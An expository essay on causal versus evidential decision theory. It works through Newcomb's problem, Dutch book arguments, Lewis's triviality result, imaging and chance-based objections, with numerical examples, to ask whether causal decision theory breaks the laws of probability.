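# Can causal decision theory obey the laws of probability?

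## What the laws of probability require and what causal decision theory calculates

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In most versions, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) calculates expected utility while holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) calculates it conditional on performing the act, so an act can rate higher because it is evidence of good things it does not cause.

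The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. EDT favours taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT favours taking both ("two-boxing"), because the million is already there or not, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed a calculation that yields the causal answer in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper made it public in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis published their own versions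 in 1980 and 1981.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has to weigh outcomes by something other than ordinary conditional probability, which critics see as a problem. An agent whose probabilities break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Whether a CDT agent is vulnerable to such bets depends largely on which law is in question.

### Credences, expectations and Dutch books

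A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who regards a coin as fair, for example, has credence 0.5 in heads. The axioms of probability place three requirements on a credence function P. No credence is negative. Any proposition that must be true has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences, so someone with credence 1/6 in rolling a five and 1/6 in rolling a six must have credence 1/3 in rolling a five or a six.

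Conditional probability comes from a ratio:

P(X | Y) = P(X & Y) / P(Y)

The probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The ratio has no value when P(Y) is zero. This is awkward for a theory that conditions on acts, since an agent may be sure that it will not perform some of them.

An expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For someone who cares only about money, a ticket that pays $6 if a fair die lands on six and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of $1. The axioms and the ratio formula imply the law of total expectation: an overall expectation equals the average of the conditional expectations, weighted by the probability of each condition. For example, even rolls of a fair die average 4 and odd rolls average 3, so all rolls together average 3.5.

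The best-known argument that credences should obey the axioms is about betting, and goes back to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. She will regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects exactly $1. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, a bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would have to pay out $1, again losing 20 cents.

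The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this sort for each axiom an agent might violate. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse: if an agent's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

It is less clear how much the argument proves. The forecaster could refuse to bet, or a generous or confused bookmaker could take the other side of both tickets and hand her a sure 20 cents. Alan Hájek bases his "Czech book" argument for breaking the axioms on this second possibility. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti regarded incoherent credences as a kind of inconsistency. That reading seems safer here, and on it the loss matters because it shows that the forecaster values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20.

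A sure loss for a CDT agent would not by itself show that its credences break an axiom, because Dutch books also exist against agents whose credences satisfy all three axioms but who break some other norm, such as one about how credences should change over time. One would also have to look at when the agent took each bet and how its own choices affected the payoffs. Bets on one's own acts are a further complication for CDT. A bet on whether I will do something gives me a reason to do it or not to, so it can change the credence it was meant to measure, much as a thermometer can warm or cool the liquid around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this comparison in defending the view that a deliberating agent may have credences about its own acts, even if bets are a poor way to measure them.

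### One formula for each theory

Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, his 1981 paper, begins by remarking that the best-known form of decision theory manages without the idea that one should do what will most tend to cause good results. His remedy changes a single term in the formula. Let K range over hypotheses about the world, and let u(A, K) be the utility of doing A if K is true. The conditional expectation of A, which EDT uses, is

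V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K)

and the causal expectation of A, which CDT uses, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

with both sums running over every K. EDT weighs each hypothesis by its probability given the act. CDT uses the same weights for all the acts.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A commuter's knee aches faintly before rain, and without her noticing, the ache makes her more likely to carry her umbrella. Based on years of records, her credence in a dry afternoon is 0.3 given that she carries it and 0.8 given that she leaves it at home. She thinks the two acts equally likely, so her overall credence in a dry afternoon is 0.55. A dry afternoon is worth 10 to her. Carrying the umbrella is worth 1 whatever the weather, because she is fond of it.

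The conditional expectation is 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4 for carrying and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for leaving. The causal expectation is 0.55 × 10 + 1 = 6.5 for carrying and 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 for leaving. Under EDT, she should leave an umbrella she loves at home to have better grounds for expecting sun. Gibbard and Harper said that V measures an act's value as news and U measures its efficacy, and in this case it is hard to see why she should give up the pleasure of carrying the umbrella for better news.

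The law of total expectation requires her two conditional expectations to average to her overall expectation, and they do, since half of 4 plus half of 8 is 6. The causal expectations also average 6, but this is because the umbrella happens to add the same amount in every weather. If the umbrella were worth 1 only in the rain, the conditional expectations would average 5.85 and the causal ones 5.725. The averaging test checks whether the average matches the agent's overall expectation, and the causal formula doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass it.

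### Dependency hypotheses

The causal formula gives sensible answers only if K is what Lewis calls a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. The commuter has two to consider, "dry whatever I do" and "rain whatever I do", but other cases need more.

A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. Suppose a pass is worth 10 and the effort of studying subtracts 2. If he uses "pass" and "fail" as the hypotheses in the causal formula, with credence p in passing, studying gets 10p − 2 and not studying gets 10p. His mistake is to treat "pass" and "fail" as dependency hypotheses, when neither specifies whether passing depends on studying.

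A proper list for him would have three possibilities: he would pass either way (credence 0.2, say), he would fail either way (0.3), or he would pass only if he studied (0.5). If he studies, he passes under the first and third, so the causal expectation of studying is 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5. If he doesn't study, he passes only under the first, so the causal expectation is 0.2 × 10, or 2, and he should therefore study.

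The example also shows why holding K fixed expresses causal influence. Nothing the student does now can change which dependency hypothesis is true, so the weights are the same for every act. The acts' scores differ only because of u(A, K), which depends on what each act would bring about if K were true. If the weights varied with the act, as they do in EDT, an act could score well merely because it is a sign that the agent is in a lucky situation.

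If outcomes depend partly on chance, a dependency hypothesis cannot specify the outcome of every act. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow reads Lewis as letting each hypothesis specify the objective chances that outcomes would have under each act, so that u(A, K) is itself an average. Skyrms preferred to list the causally relevant factors that the agent cannot influence at the time of choice. Gallow shows that the two approaches give the same expectations under fairly mild assumptions about the agent's evidence.

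The phrase "at the time of choice" matters because using chances from an earlier time can change which act the calculation favours. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) imagine a prisoner in a tower who could have drugged his guards last night but did not. Yesterday, the most likely way for him to attempt an escape today began with drugging the guards and ended in freedom. This morning the guards are wide awake, so an attempt would almost surely fail. He should use this morning's chances. Elstein and Williams point out that in Newcomb's problem, their version of the causal calculation would favour taking one box if it used the chances from before the prediction. CDT's familiar verdict, taking both boxes, therefore depends on which moment's chances are used as well as on the formula.

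### Counterfactuals, supposition and imaging

Gibbard and Harper wrote the theory differently. They used the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then S would be the case", which they abbreviated as A □→ S:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) u(A, S)

Here S ranges over states of the world. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would hold under one act if and only if it would hold under the other. Dorst takes this definition from them in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. The weather is such a state for the commuter. Her credence that it would be dry if she carried the umbrella equals her credence that it will be dry, 0.55, so the formula gives the same 6.5 as before.

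This version of CDT can break the laws of probability when there is no fact about what would happen if you performed an act. In Gallow's example, you can pay $100 for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet I would lose $100" are both false, and you should have credence zero in each. The formula multiplies both losses by zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero, no worse than declining. The weights for this act sum to 0, but the laws of probability require them to sum to 1. Lewis's version avoids the problem by requiring only determinate chances.

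A more general way of writing the theory covers EDT as well. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, following James Joyce, describes both theories in terms of a supposition function: a rule that turns an agent's credences P into the probabilities Pᴬ it uses to assess act A. The only condition is that Pᴬ must itself obey the axioms and give A probability 1. The expected utility of the act is then the expected utility according to Pᴬ. EDT results if the rule is to condition on A. Lewis's CDT results if the rule is

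Pᴬ(X) = Σ P(K) P(X | A & K)

which conditions on the act inside each dependency hypothesis while leaving the weights of the hypotheses alone.

There are two ways to suppose the same thing, and this distinction is older than decision theory's use of it and does not depend on it. In Elstein and Williams' example, if Nixon *had* pressed the nuclear button in the 1970s, there would have been a war. But if he *did* in fact press it, some failsafe must have stopped the launch, because we know that no war took place. CDT evaluates an act by supposing it in the first way, as a change in the world, and tracing its effects forward. EDT supposes the act in the second way, as if it were new evidence.

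Imaging is a way to make causal supposition ("what would happen if") precise. Imaging on an act moves the probability of each possible world in which the agent does not perform the act to the nearest world in which the agent does. Suppose the commuter now has only three possibilities: rain with her umbrella, rain without it, and a dry day without it. She is considering leaving the umbrella at home.

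| World | Credence | After conditioning on leaving it | After imaging on leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it, dry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Carries it, rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning deletes the third world and scales up the other two in proportion, so her probability for rain falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Imaging moves the third world's 0.5 to the second world, which has the same weather and differs only in the act and its effects. Her probability for rain stays at 0.7, as it should if umbrellas don't affect clouds. The numbers in each column sum to 1.

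Joyce and Howard Sobel allow a more liberal version of imaging, in which a world's probability may spread over several worlds instead of going to the single nearest one. The result depends on which worlds count as near. If the commuter had regarded the dry world as the nearest to the third, imaging would have made leaving the umbrella look like a way of stopping the rain. Causal judgements have to guide the choice of which worlds count as near, and when those judgements are hard to make, the calculation is hard too.

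The formulas agree over a wide range of cases. Gallow orders them by how much they assume. The formulas of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume there is a fact about which outcome each act would produce, those of Lewis and Skyrms assume only a fact about the chances, and those of Sobel and Joyce need neither. When there is a fact about the outcome and the imaging rule follows the chances, all of them give the same expectations. An objection to CDT that works against only one formula is therefore better read as an objection to that formula than to CDT itself.

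Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival to CDT, recommends that an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* starts its case for FDT with the objection that CDT's dependency hypotheses are "systematically impoverished".

### Four meanings of "lawful"

Critics who say that CDT breaks the laws of probability make at least four different complaints, and one can apply to an agent when the others do not.

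The narrowest complaint is that the numbers an agent uses to assess some act violate the axioms. Lewis's version avoids this because his weights are ordinary credences in hypotheses of which exactly one is true, so none is negative and they sum to 1. Imaging also yields a probability function, and Elga's definition of a supposition function requires one. The complaint can apply only to the counterfactual formula, in cases like the coin. Satisfying the axioms for each act is a weak requirement, however. An agent may use one probability function to assess carrying the umbrella and another to assess leaving it, and the axioms do not settle how the two must relate to each other or to the agent's actual credences. The ratio formula defines conditional probability but does not require anyone to weigh outcomes by conditional probabilities, which will matter for whether two-boxing breaks an axiom.

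A stronger requirement is that bets priced before the choice agree with bets priced during it. Suppose that before the commuter makes up her mind, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the afternoon is dry, but is refunded if she leaves the umbrella at home. Her fair price is 30 cents, because her credence in a dry afternoon given that she carries the umbrella is 0.3. Later, while she is choosing, someone offers her the same $1 prize for a dry afternoon if she carries the umbrella. CDT now holds the weather fixed, and the prize adds 55 cents to the value of carrying it. A bookmaker who can trade at both prices may be able to construct a Dutch book. But the commuter may not have contradicted herself. The forecaster with the two rain tickets did, because she valued one sure dollar at $1.20. The commuter valued a prize in two settings, and she was working out what her act would bring about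 only in the second.

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent who knows that the chance of an event is 0.8 should have credence 0.8 in it, provided the agent has no inadmissible evidence (roughly, evidence that bypasses the chances, such as a glimpse of the future). Elstein and Williams propose a similar norm for supposition, in which the probability of B on the supposition of A should match the agent's expectation of the chance of B given A. An agent's credences can differ from these expected chances. If a trusted oracle announces that a fair coin now in the air will land heads, it seems right to be nearly certain of heads, but the expected chance of winning a bet on heads is still 0.5. Elstein and Williams do not want to exempt such evidence from their norm, because testing hypotheses about the past requires ignoring what one knows of the outcome. They leave open what the person with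 the oracle should do when offered the bet. An agent could therefore respect known chances in its credences and still seem to ignore what it knows when it chooses.

Finally, one may require that an agent not bet against what it believes. This requirement is mainly about how the agent acts on its credences, since an agent whose credences obey the axioms could still violate it. If I think a theory is more likely true than false, care only about endorsing truths, and know that my answer cannot affect whether the theory is true, surely I should endorse it. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a case in which, it argues, CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that it is certain to win.

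In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) use "law-abiding" to refer to the laws of nature, not the laws of probability. They worry that standard CDT is biased against endorsing deterministic theories, and even recommends denying Newtonian physics however confident one is of it. Such cases test whether an agent bets in line with its beliefs. They arise because CDT tells the agent to hold fixed whatever it cannot influence, which includes the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the two together entail what the agent will do. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that nobody can then hold both fixed and still suppose a different act.

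## Newcomb's problem: does taking both boxes break a law of probability?

From here on, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent cares only about money and begins with credence 0.5 in each choice. Her payoffs in dollars are:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

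EDT weighs these payoffs by their probabilities given the act, which produces the conditional expectations:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

CDT uses the agent's overall credence that the million is there, which is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5. The two dependency hypotheses are "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Each has weight 0.5 for both acts, so the causal expectations are:

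One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

Both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

EDT therefore favours one box by $979,000, and CDT favours both by $1,000. FDT also favours one box if the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision procedure, because setting the procedure's output then also sets the prediction.

The causal advantage of taking both boxes is $1,000, whatever the agent believes about the opaque box. The philosopher Huw Price shows this algebraically in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). The probability that the opaque box is empty enters both causal expectations in the same way, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

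The totals do depend on what she believes, and so on what she expects to do. If she is 90% confident of taking one box, her credence in the million is 0.892, and the causal expectations are 892,000 for one box and 893,000 for both. If she is almost sure of taking both, they fall to about 10,000 and 11,000. An agent who is about to take both boxes therefore expects roughly $11,000 under either theory, not the 501,000 calculated for CDT. The theories differ on the value of taking one box. It is $990,000 under EDT but about $10,000 under CDT, because by then she thinks the opaque box is almost certainly empty.

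### The probabilities behind the causal figures

If two-boxing broke an axiom of probability, the fault would have to show up in the weights. There are four possible worlds to weigh:

| World | Credence | Conditioning on one box | Causal supposition of one box | Causal supposition of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
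| Both boxes, million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The causal columns come from imaging, which here moves the probability of each world where the supposed act isn't performed to the world with the same box contents where it is. Every number is zero or more, each column sums to 1, and the supposed act gets probability 1. The probability of a proposition true in several worlds is the sum of those worlds' probabilities, so the addition axiom also holds. The expected payoff is exactly 500,000 in the one-box column and 501,000 in the two-box column.

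The result doesn't depend on these numbers. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) presents Lewis's and Sobel's theories as two cases of one scheme. For each world the agent might be in, the scheme supplies a probability distribution over what would happen if she performed the act. It then averages these distributions, weighting each by her credence in that world. An average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so the scheme obeys the axioms whatever the payoffs and credences are.

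A careless choice of states can still produce the wrong answer. Suppose the agent sorts the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences 0.99 and 0.01. If she uses those weights for both acts, she gets the evidential figures, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, while believing she is following CDT. Her error is to treat whether the prediction is right as fixed, when her choice affects it. If the predictor has predicted one box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to correct the calculation. The probability that the prediction would be right if she took one box is the probability that the predictor predicted one box, which is 0.5. With that correction, the answers are 500,000 and 501,000 again.

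One version of CDT fails to supply proper probabilities. In several papers Sobel used a strict conditional, which counts an outcome only if it is already the case and would remain so, or if the act would cause it. Schwarz points out in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that some of what would be true if the agent acted may meet neither condition. The weights can then sum to less than 1, which moves the expected utility towards zero. For example, if an agent cares only about performing a certain act and gives every world where she performs it a value of 1, she should value the act at 1, but the strict formula can give it a lower value. Schwarz suspects that Sobel didn't notice he had strengthened the ordinary counterfactual. With Stalnaker's ordinary conditional, the weights sum to 1.

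### Lewis's triviality result

In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, the weight 0.5 is the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". This differs from the conditional probability of the million given one-boxing, which is 0.99. It is natural to equate the probability of "if A, then B" with the probability of B given A. For example, someone who hears "if the die landed even, it landed six" will probably give it probability 1/3, which is the probability of a six given an even number. If counterfactuals worked this way, CDT would weigh the million at 0.99 for one-boxing and would be the same theory as EDT.

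In Newcomb's problem the two numbers plainly differ. In 1976 Lewis proved something much more general, that no reading of "if" could make them agree across the board. Suppose that for any A and B there is a proposition A → B, and that

P(A → B) = P(B | A)

whenever A has positive probability. Suppose also that this holds for the agent's present credences and for any credences she could reach by conditioning on new evidence. Lewis's triviality result is that P(B | A) must then equal P(B) whenever A leaves both B and not-B possible. No proposition could ever be evidence for another one that it left open.

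The proof is short. By the laws of probability,

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) P(B) + P(A → B | not-B) P(not-B)

If the agent learns B, her new credences must still satisfy P(A → B) = P(B | A), so P(A → B | B) = P(B | A and B) = 1. If she learns not-B instead, the same reasoning gives P(A → B | not-B) = P(B | A and not-B) = 0. Averaging these two values, weighted by P(B) and P(not-B), gives P(A → B) = P(B). But P(A → B) equals P(B | A) by assumption, so P(B | A) = P(B). For the die, this would make 1/3 equal to 1/6. For the million and taking one box, it would make 0.99 equal to 0.5.

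One could try to avoid this result by letting the meaning of A → B change each time the agent learns something. That seems a serious drawback, since she could no longer ask whether new evidence had made the same conditional more likely. The result doesn't rule out building causal weights from conditional probabilities given more than the act alone, as Lewis's own version of CDT does.

The triviality result does not support the charge that causal decision theory breaks a law of probability. It shows that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal a conditional probability, and causal decision theorists who use counterfactuals need this to be true.

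Later triviality results apply directly to counterfactuals, and one can get such a result by replacing credence with chance in the same proof. Suppose the chance of "if A were so, B would be so" always equals the chance of B given A. Chances change as events unfold, and on the usual view they change by conditioning on what has happened. It then follows that A never makes any difference to the chance of B. This is a problem for anyone who holds both Gibbard and Harper's formula and that link between counterfactuals and chance. It doesn't affect versions of CDT that don't use the probability of a conditional, such as Lewis's, Skyrms's and Joyce's. Elstein and Williams base CDT on causal supposition and think that counterfactuals, if they match it, are useful mainly for deliberating and for giving other people one's reasons. On that view, the triviality results threaten a convenient way of stating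 the theory.

### Joyce's representation theorem

The table of worlds shows that CDT's probabilities obey the laws of probability in one example. A representation theorem starts instead from an agent's preferences. It shows that if they meet certain conditions, some probability function and utility function yield expected utilities that rank her options as she does. Some of the conditions are normative, such as transitivity: an agent who prefers one act to a second and the second to a third should prefer the first to the third. Others are structural and mostly ensure that there are enough options to measure her attitudes precisely.

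Brad Armendt published a theorem of this kind for CDT in 1986, and Joyce gave a more general one in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce's theorem yields either CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT), depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula. The agent is following CDT if they express what the act would bring about, and EDT if they express what the act is evidence for.

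This helps to answer the charge of incoherence, since someone who takes both boxes can have preferences that meet the theorem's conditions and are based on probabilities that obey the usual laws. The theorem is general enough that a one-boxer can meet its conditions equally well, so we can't use it to decide which theory is right.

All representation theorems have a further limit. They show that an agent's preferences are *as if* she were maximising expected utility with certain probabilities, but those may not be the probabilities she actually has. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has credence 0.4 in heads because of a coin's past tosses, but he is confused about betting, and his preferences among bets are as if his credence were 0.6. Applying a representation theorem to his preferences would yield 0.6. A causalist therefore needs another argument to defend CDT as advice about acting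 on one's actual credences.

### The averaging test

A critic could accept that each act's causal expectation is calculated from a proper probability function and still ask how the two expectations are related. The averaging test compares their weighted average with the agent's overall expectation.

Her overall expectation comes straight from her credences in the four worlds:

0.495 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.005 × 1,001,000 + 0.495 × 1,000 = 500,500

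The conditional expectations pass, as the law of total expectation requires, because half of 990,000 plus half of 11,000 is 500,500. The causal expectations also pass, because half of 500,000 plus half of 501,000 is 500,500.

As with the umbrella that was worth the same in every weather, CDT passes because the extra $1,000 adds to whatever is in the opaque box. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts are correlated. So in this case, ignoring the correlation between her choice and the contents of the box, as CDT does, leaves the total unchanged.

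For other payoffs the gap between the overall expectation and the averaged causal expectations is

Σ [P(A & K) − P(A) P(K)] u(A, K)

where the sum runs over every combination of an act A and a dependency hypothesis K. The difference in square brackets measures how far the act and the hypothesis are correlated. With two acts and two hypotheses, the sum reduces to one correlation term multiplied by one payoff term. In Newcomb's problem the correlation term is 0.495 − 0.25, or 0.245. The payoff term is how much more the million adds for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. It adds exactly $1,000,000 for each, so the payoff term is zero and so is the gap.

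A small change to the rules breaks this pattern. Suppose a two-boxer gets the $1,000 only if the opaque box is empty. The million then adds $1,000,000 to a one-boxer's payoff but only $999,000 to a two-boxer's, because the two-boxer loses the $1,000 when the million is there. CDT still favours taking both boxes, by $500,500 to $500,000. These figures average $500,250, but the agent's overall expectation is $500,495. The shortfall of $245 is 0.245 times the $1,000 difference between the amounts the million adds. The conditional expectations are now $990,000 for one box and $10,990 for both, and they average $500,495, as they must.

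An agent can fail the test without breaking an axiom of probability. The law of total expectation relates her overall expectation to her *conditional* expectations, and the values CDT assigns to acts are not conditional expectations. But if she fails, the value she places on her acts, taken together, differs from the amount she expects to get, so an objection based on bets is still possible even if she satisfies every axiom.

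### When the outcome is a matter of chance

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, credence should follow known chance. In symbols,

C(X | the chance of X is x, and E) = x

where C is a reasonable initial credence function and E is any admissible evidence. If the agent isn't sure what the chance is, her credence should equal the average of the chances she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

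The standard Newcomb problem does not conflict with this principle. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the present chance that it contains the million is either 1 or 0. The agent has credence 0.5 in each possibility, and her credence in the million is also 0.5. Her credence in the million given that she takes one box can still be 0.99, because on that condition she has credence 0.99 that the chance is 1. She can take both boxes without changing either credence.

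The exception for inadmissible evidence applies, for example, if you learn that a coin is fair and also that it will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. Price reports that Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" in that case to have credence 1/2 in heads on the next toss. Price thinks that this sensible exception conflicts with Lewis's decision theory, and he designs a family of games to show it.

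In one of them, God offers you a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. You lose nothing if you are wrong, and you may decline to bet. Satan, who is also truthful, then tells you that the coin is fair, but that on the future occasions when you bet, it will land tails about 99% of the time, and when you don't bet, it will land tails about half the time. Nobody supposes that your betting influences the coin.

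If you go by the chances, a bet on heads is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50, and a bet on tails is worth 0.5 × $50 = $25. If you go by what Satan told you, heads is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, and tails is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50.

Price first considers the game without the option of declining. You are then certain to bet, so Satan's information makes your credence in heads 0.01, and under Lewis's exception you should use it and bet on tails. If you can decline, 0.01 is only your credence in heads *given that you bet*. Lewis insisted that CDT must use unconditional credences, or it would turn into EDT. Price takes your unconditional credence to be 0.5, in which case CDT recommends heads. It would be very odd if being allowed to refuse free money changed which bet was better. Yet if Lewis recommends heads in both games, he ignores inadmissible evidence, and if he recommends tails in both, he seems to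 abandon CDT.

Lewis was aware of such cases and wrote that he had no firm views about them. Later defenders of CDT have been more willing to take a position. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that CDT should hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence, including the actual outcomes of chance processes. He starts from the everyday observation that if you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems right to say that you would have won, even though the chance was only 50%.

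Gallow's main example is a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. A trustworthy oracle has told you that the coin will land tails. A version of CDT that goes by the chances values the bet at $25 whatever the oracle says, so it recommends betting. Gallow agrees with critics that this is terrible advice. If CDT holds the outcome of the toss fixed, the bet is a sure loss of $50 and you should decline.

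The same treatment works for Price's game, and it casts doubt on his figure of 0.5. Let b be your credence that you will bet. By the laws of probability, your unconditional credence in heads is

0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49b

Your credence in heads is 0.5 only if you are sure that you won't bet, and you have little reason to refuse a free bet. If you are 95% confident that you will bet, your credence in heads is 0.0345, so the expected value under CDT is $3.45 for heads and about $48.28 for tails. Tails has the higher expected value whenever b, your credence that you will bet, exceeds about 0.34. A causalist who expects to take the free bet should therefore choose tails in both games, using only unconditional credences.

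Price anticipates that causalists might give way on the coin game, and asks how they could do so without also giving way on Newcomb's problem. He has a version with boxes to press the point. The opaque box will contain $1 million if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You can also have the usual $1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The options for a causalist look like this:

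| How CDT weighs the coin's outcomes | Coin game | Game with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| By the chances alone | Heads | Both boxes |
| By credences given the act | Tails | One box |
| By credences, with the outcome held fixed | Tails, if you expect to bet | Both boxes |

Only Gallow's proposal, in the last row, recommends both betting on tails and taking both boxes. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whichever way the coin lands, so holding the outcome fixed favours taking both. In the coin game, the better bet depends on how the coin lands, so the choice has to depend on your credence in tails. This seems a good answer to Price's question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Bales has also argued that CDT can handle foreknowledge of chance events.

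It does require changing Lewis's formula. If nothing depends on the choice except through a fair coin, there is only one dependency hypothesis, that the coin is fair whatever the agent does. The answer then depends on how one evaluates an act within that hypothesis. As Rabinowicz explains, Lewis uses the agent's credences given the act and the hypothesis, while Sobel uses the chances. The two agree unless the agent has some foreboding of how a chance process will turn out, as she does in Price's games. With credences, Lewis's formula gives the answers in the middle row and recommends taking one box when there are boxes.

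Price has a more radical response, based on Ned Hall's view of chance. Hall treats chance as an expert whose opinions a reasonable agent defers to, so no evidence counts as inadmissible. On this view, if Satan's information is good evidence for tails, the chance of tails takes it into account. Price extends the idea to causation, proposing that an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert advising the person who is choosing would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. Taking one box would then count as causing the million to be there, and CDT would agree with EDT.

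Gallow thinks that people who favour one-boxing confuse control over what to believe with control over what is the case. He imagines two boxes with identical contents. Both hold $100 if a reliable predictor expected you to take the left one, and $10 if it expected you to take the right one. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste of money whatever the boxes held, because the right box holds the same amount. Price could answer that the friend has evidence the chooser lacks, and that his own account of causation is about the chooser's perspective. I don't think the Principal Principle settles this disagreement, because both sides can have the credences it requires. They differ over which credences should guide the choice.

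### How the predictor works

Arguments about Newcomb's problem usually leave the predictor's methods unexplained. The statistician Radford Neal thinks this is why the debate has lasted so long. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he describes predictors that someone could build, and concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every case once one knows how the prediction is made.

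The predictor needn't be very good for the theories to conflict. If it is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when

1,000,000 × R > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

This holds whenever R exceeds 0.5005. A predictor could plausibly reach that level with statistics on how people of different backgrounds have chosen in the past. Neal argues that with such a predictor you should take both boxes, since it has merely put you into a category and filled the box accordingly.

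In Neal's view, a fair test must make the two theories conflict, and what an agent knows about herself can prevent that. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor looked only at her subject of study, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The theories conflict only if nothing the agent knows about herself changes how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right given her choice. Neal argues at length that ordinary people could be in that position.

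Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology. If such a simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would expect, the participant can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, because her choice may affect what it contains. This argument seems to require the simulated participant to care what the original receives. Neal accepts that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the choice can affect the prediction. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the participant may do best to choose at random.

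His conclusion leaves the conflict at 99% accuracy in place if the agent is certain that her choice has no influence on the box, as most philosophers assume. But it does suggest that taking one box appeals to people partly because they doubt this assumption, and that doubt would be reasonable when the predictor is almost never wrong.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The best-known objection to two-boxing is that if it were rational, two-boxers wouldn't end up poorer than one-boxers. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. This objection has nothing to do with the axioms of probability.

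Causalists reply that the two groups faced boxes with different contents. The million was already there for 99% of the one-boxers but only 1% of the two-boxers. Among people who faced the same contents, those who took both boxes always got $1,000 more. Joyce argues that a one-boxer who has just won the million must admit that the money was there whatever she did, and that she passed up another $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly.

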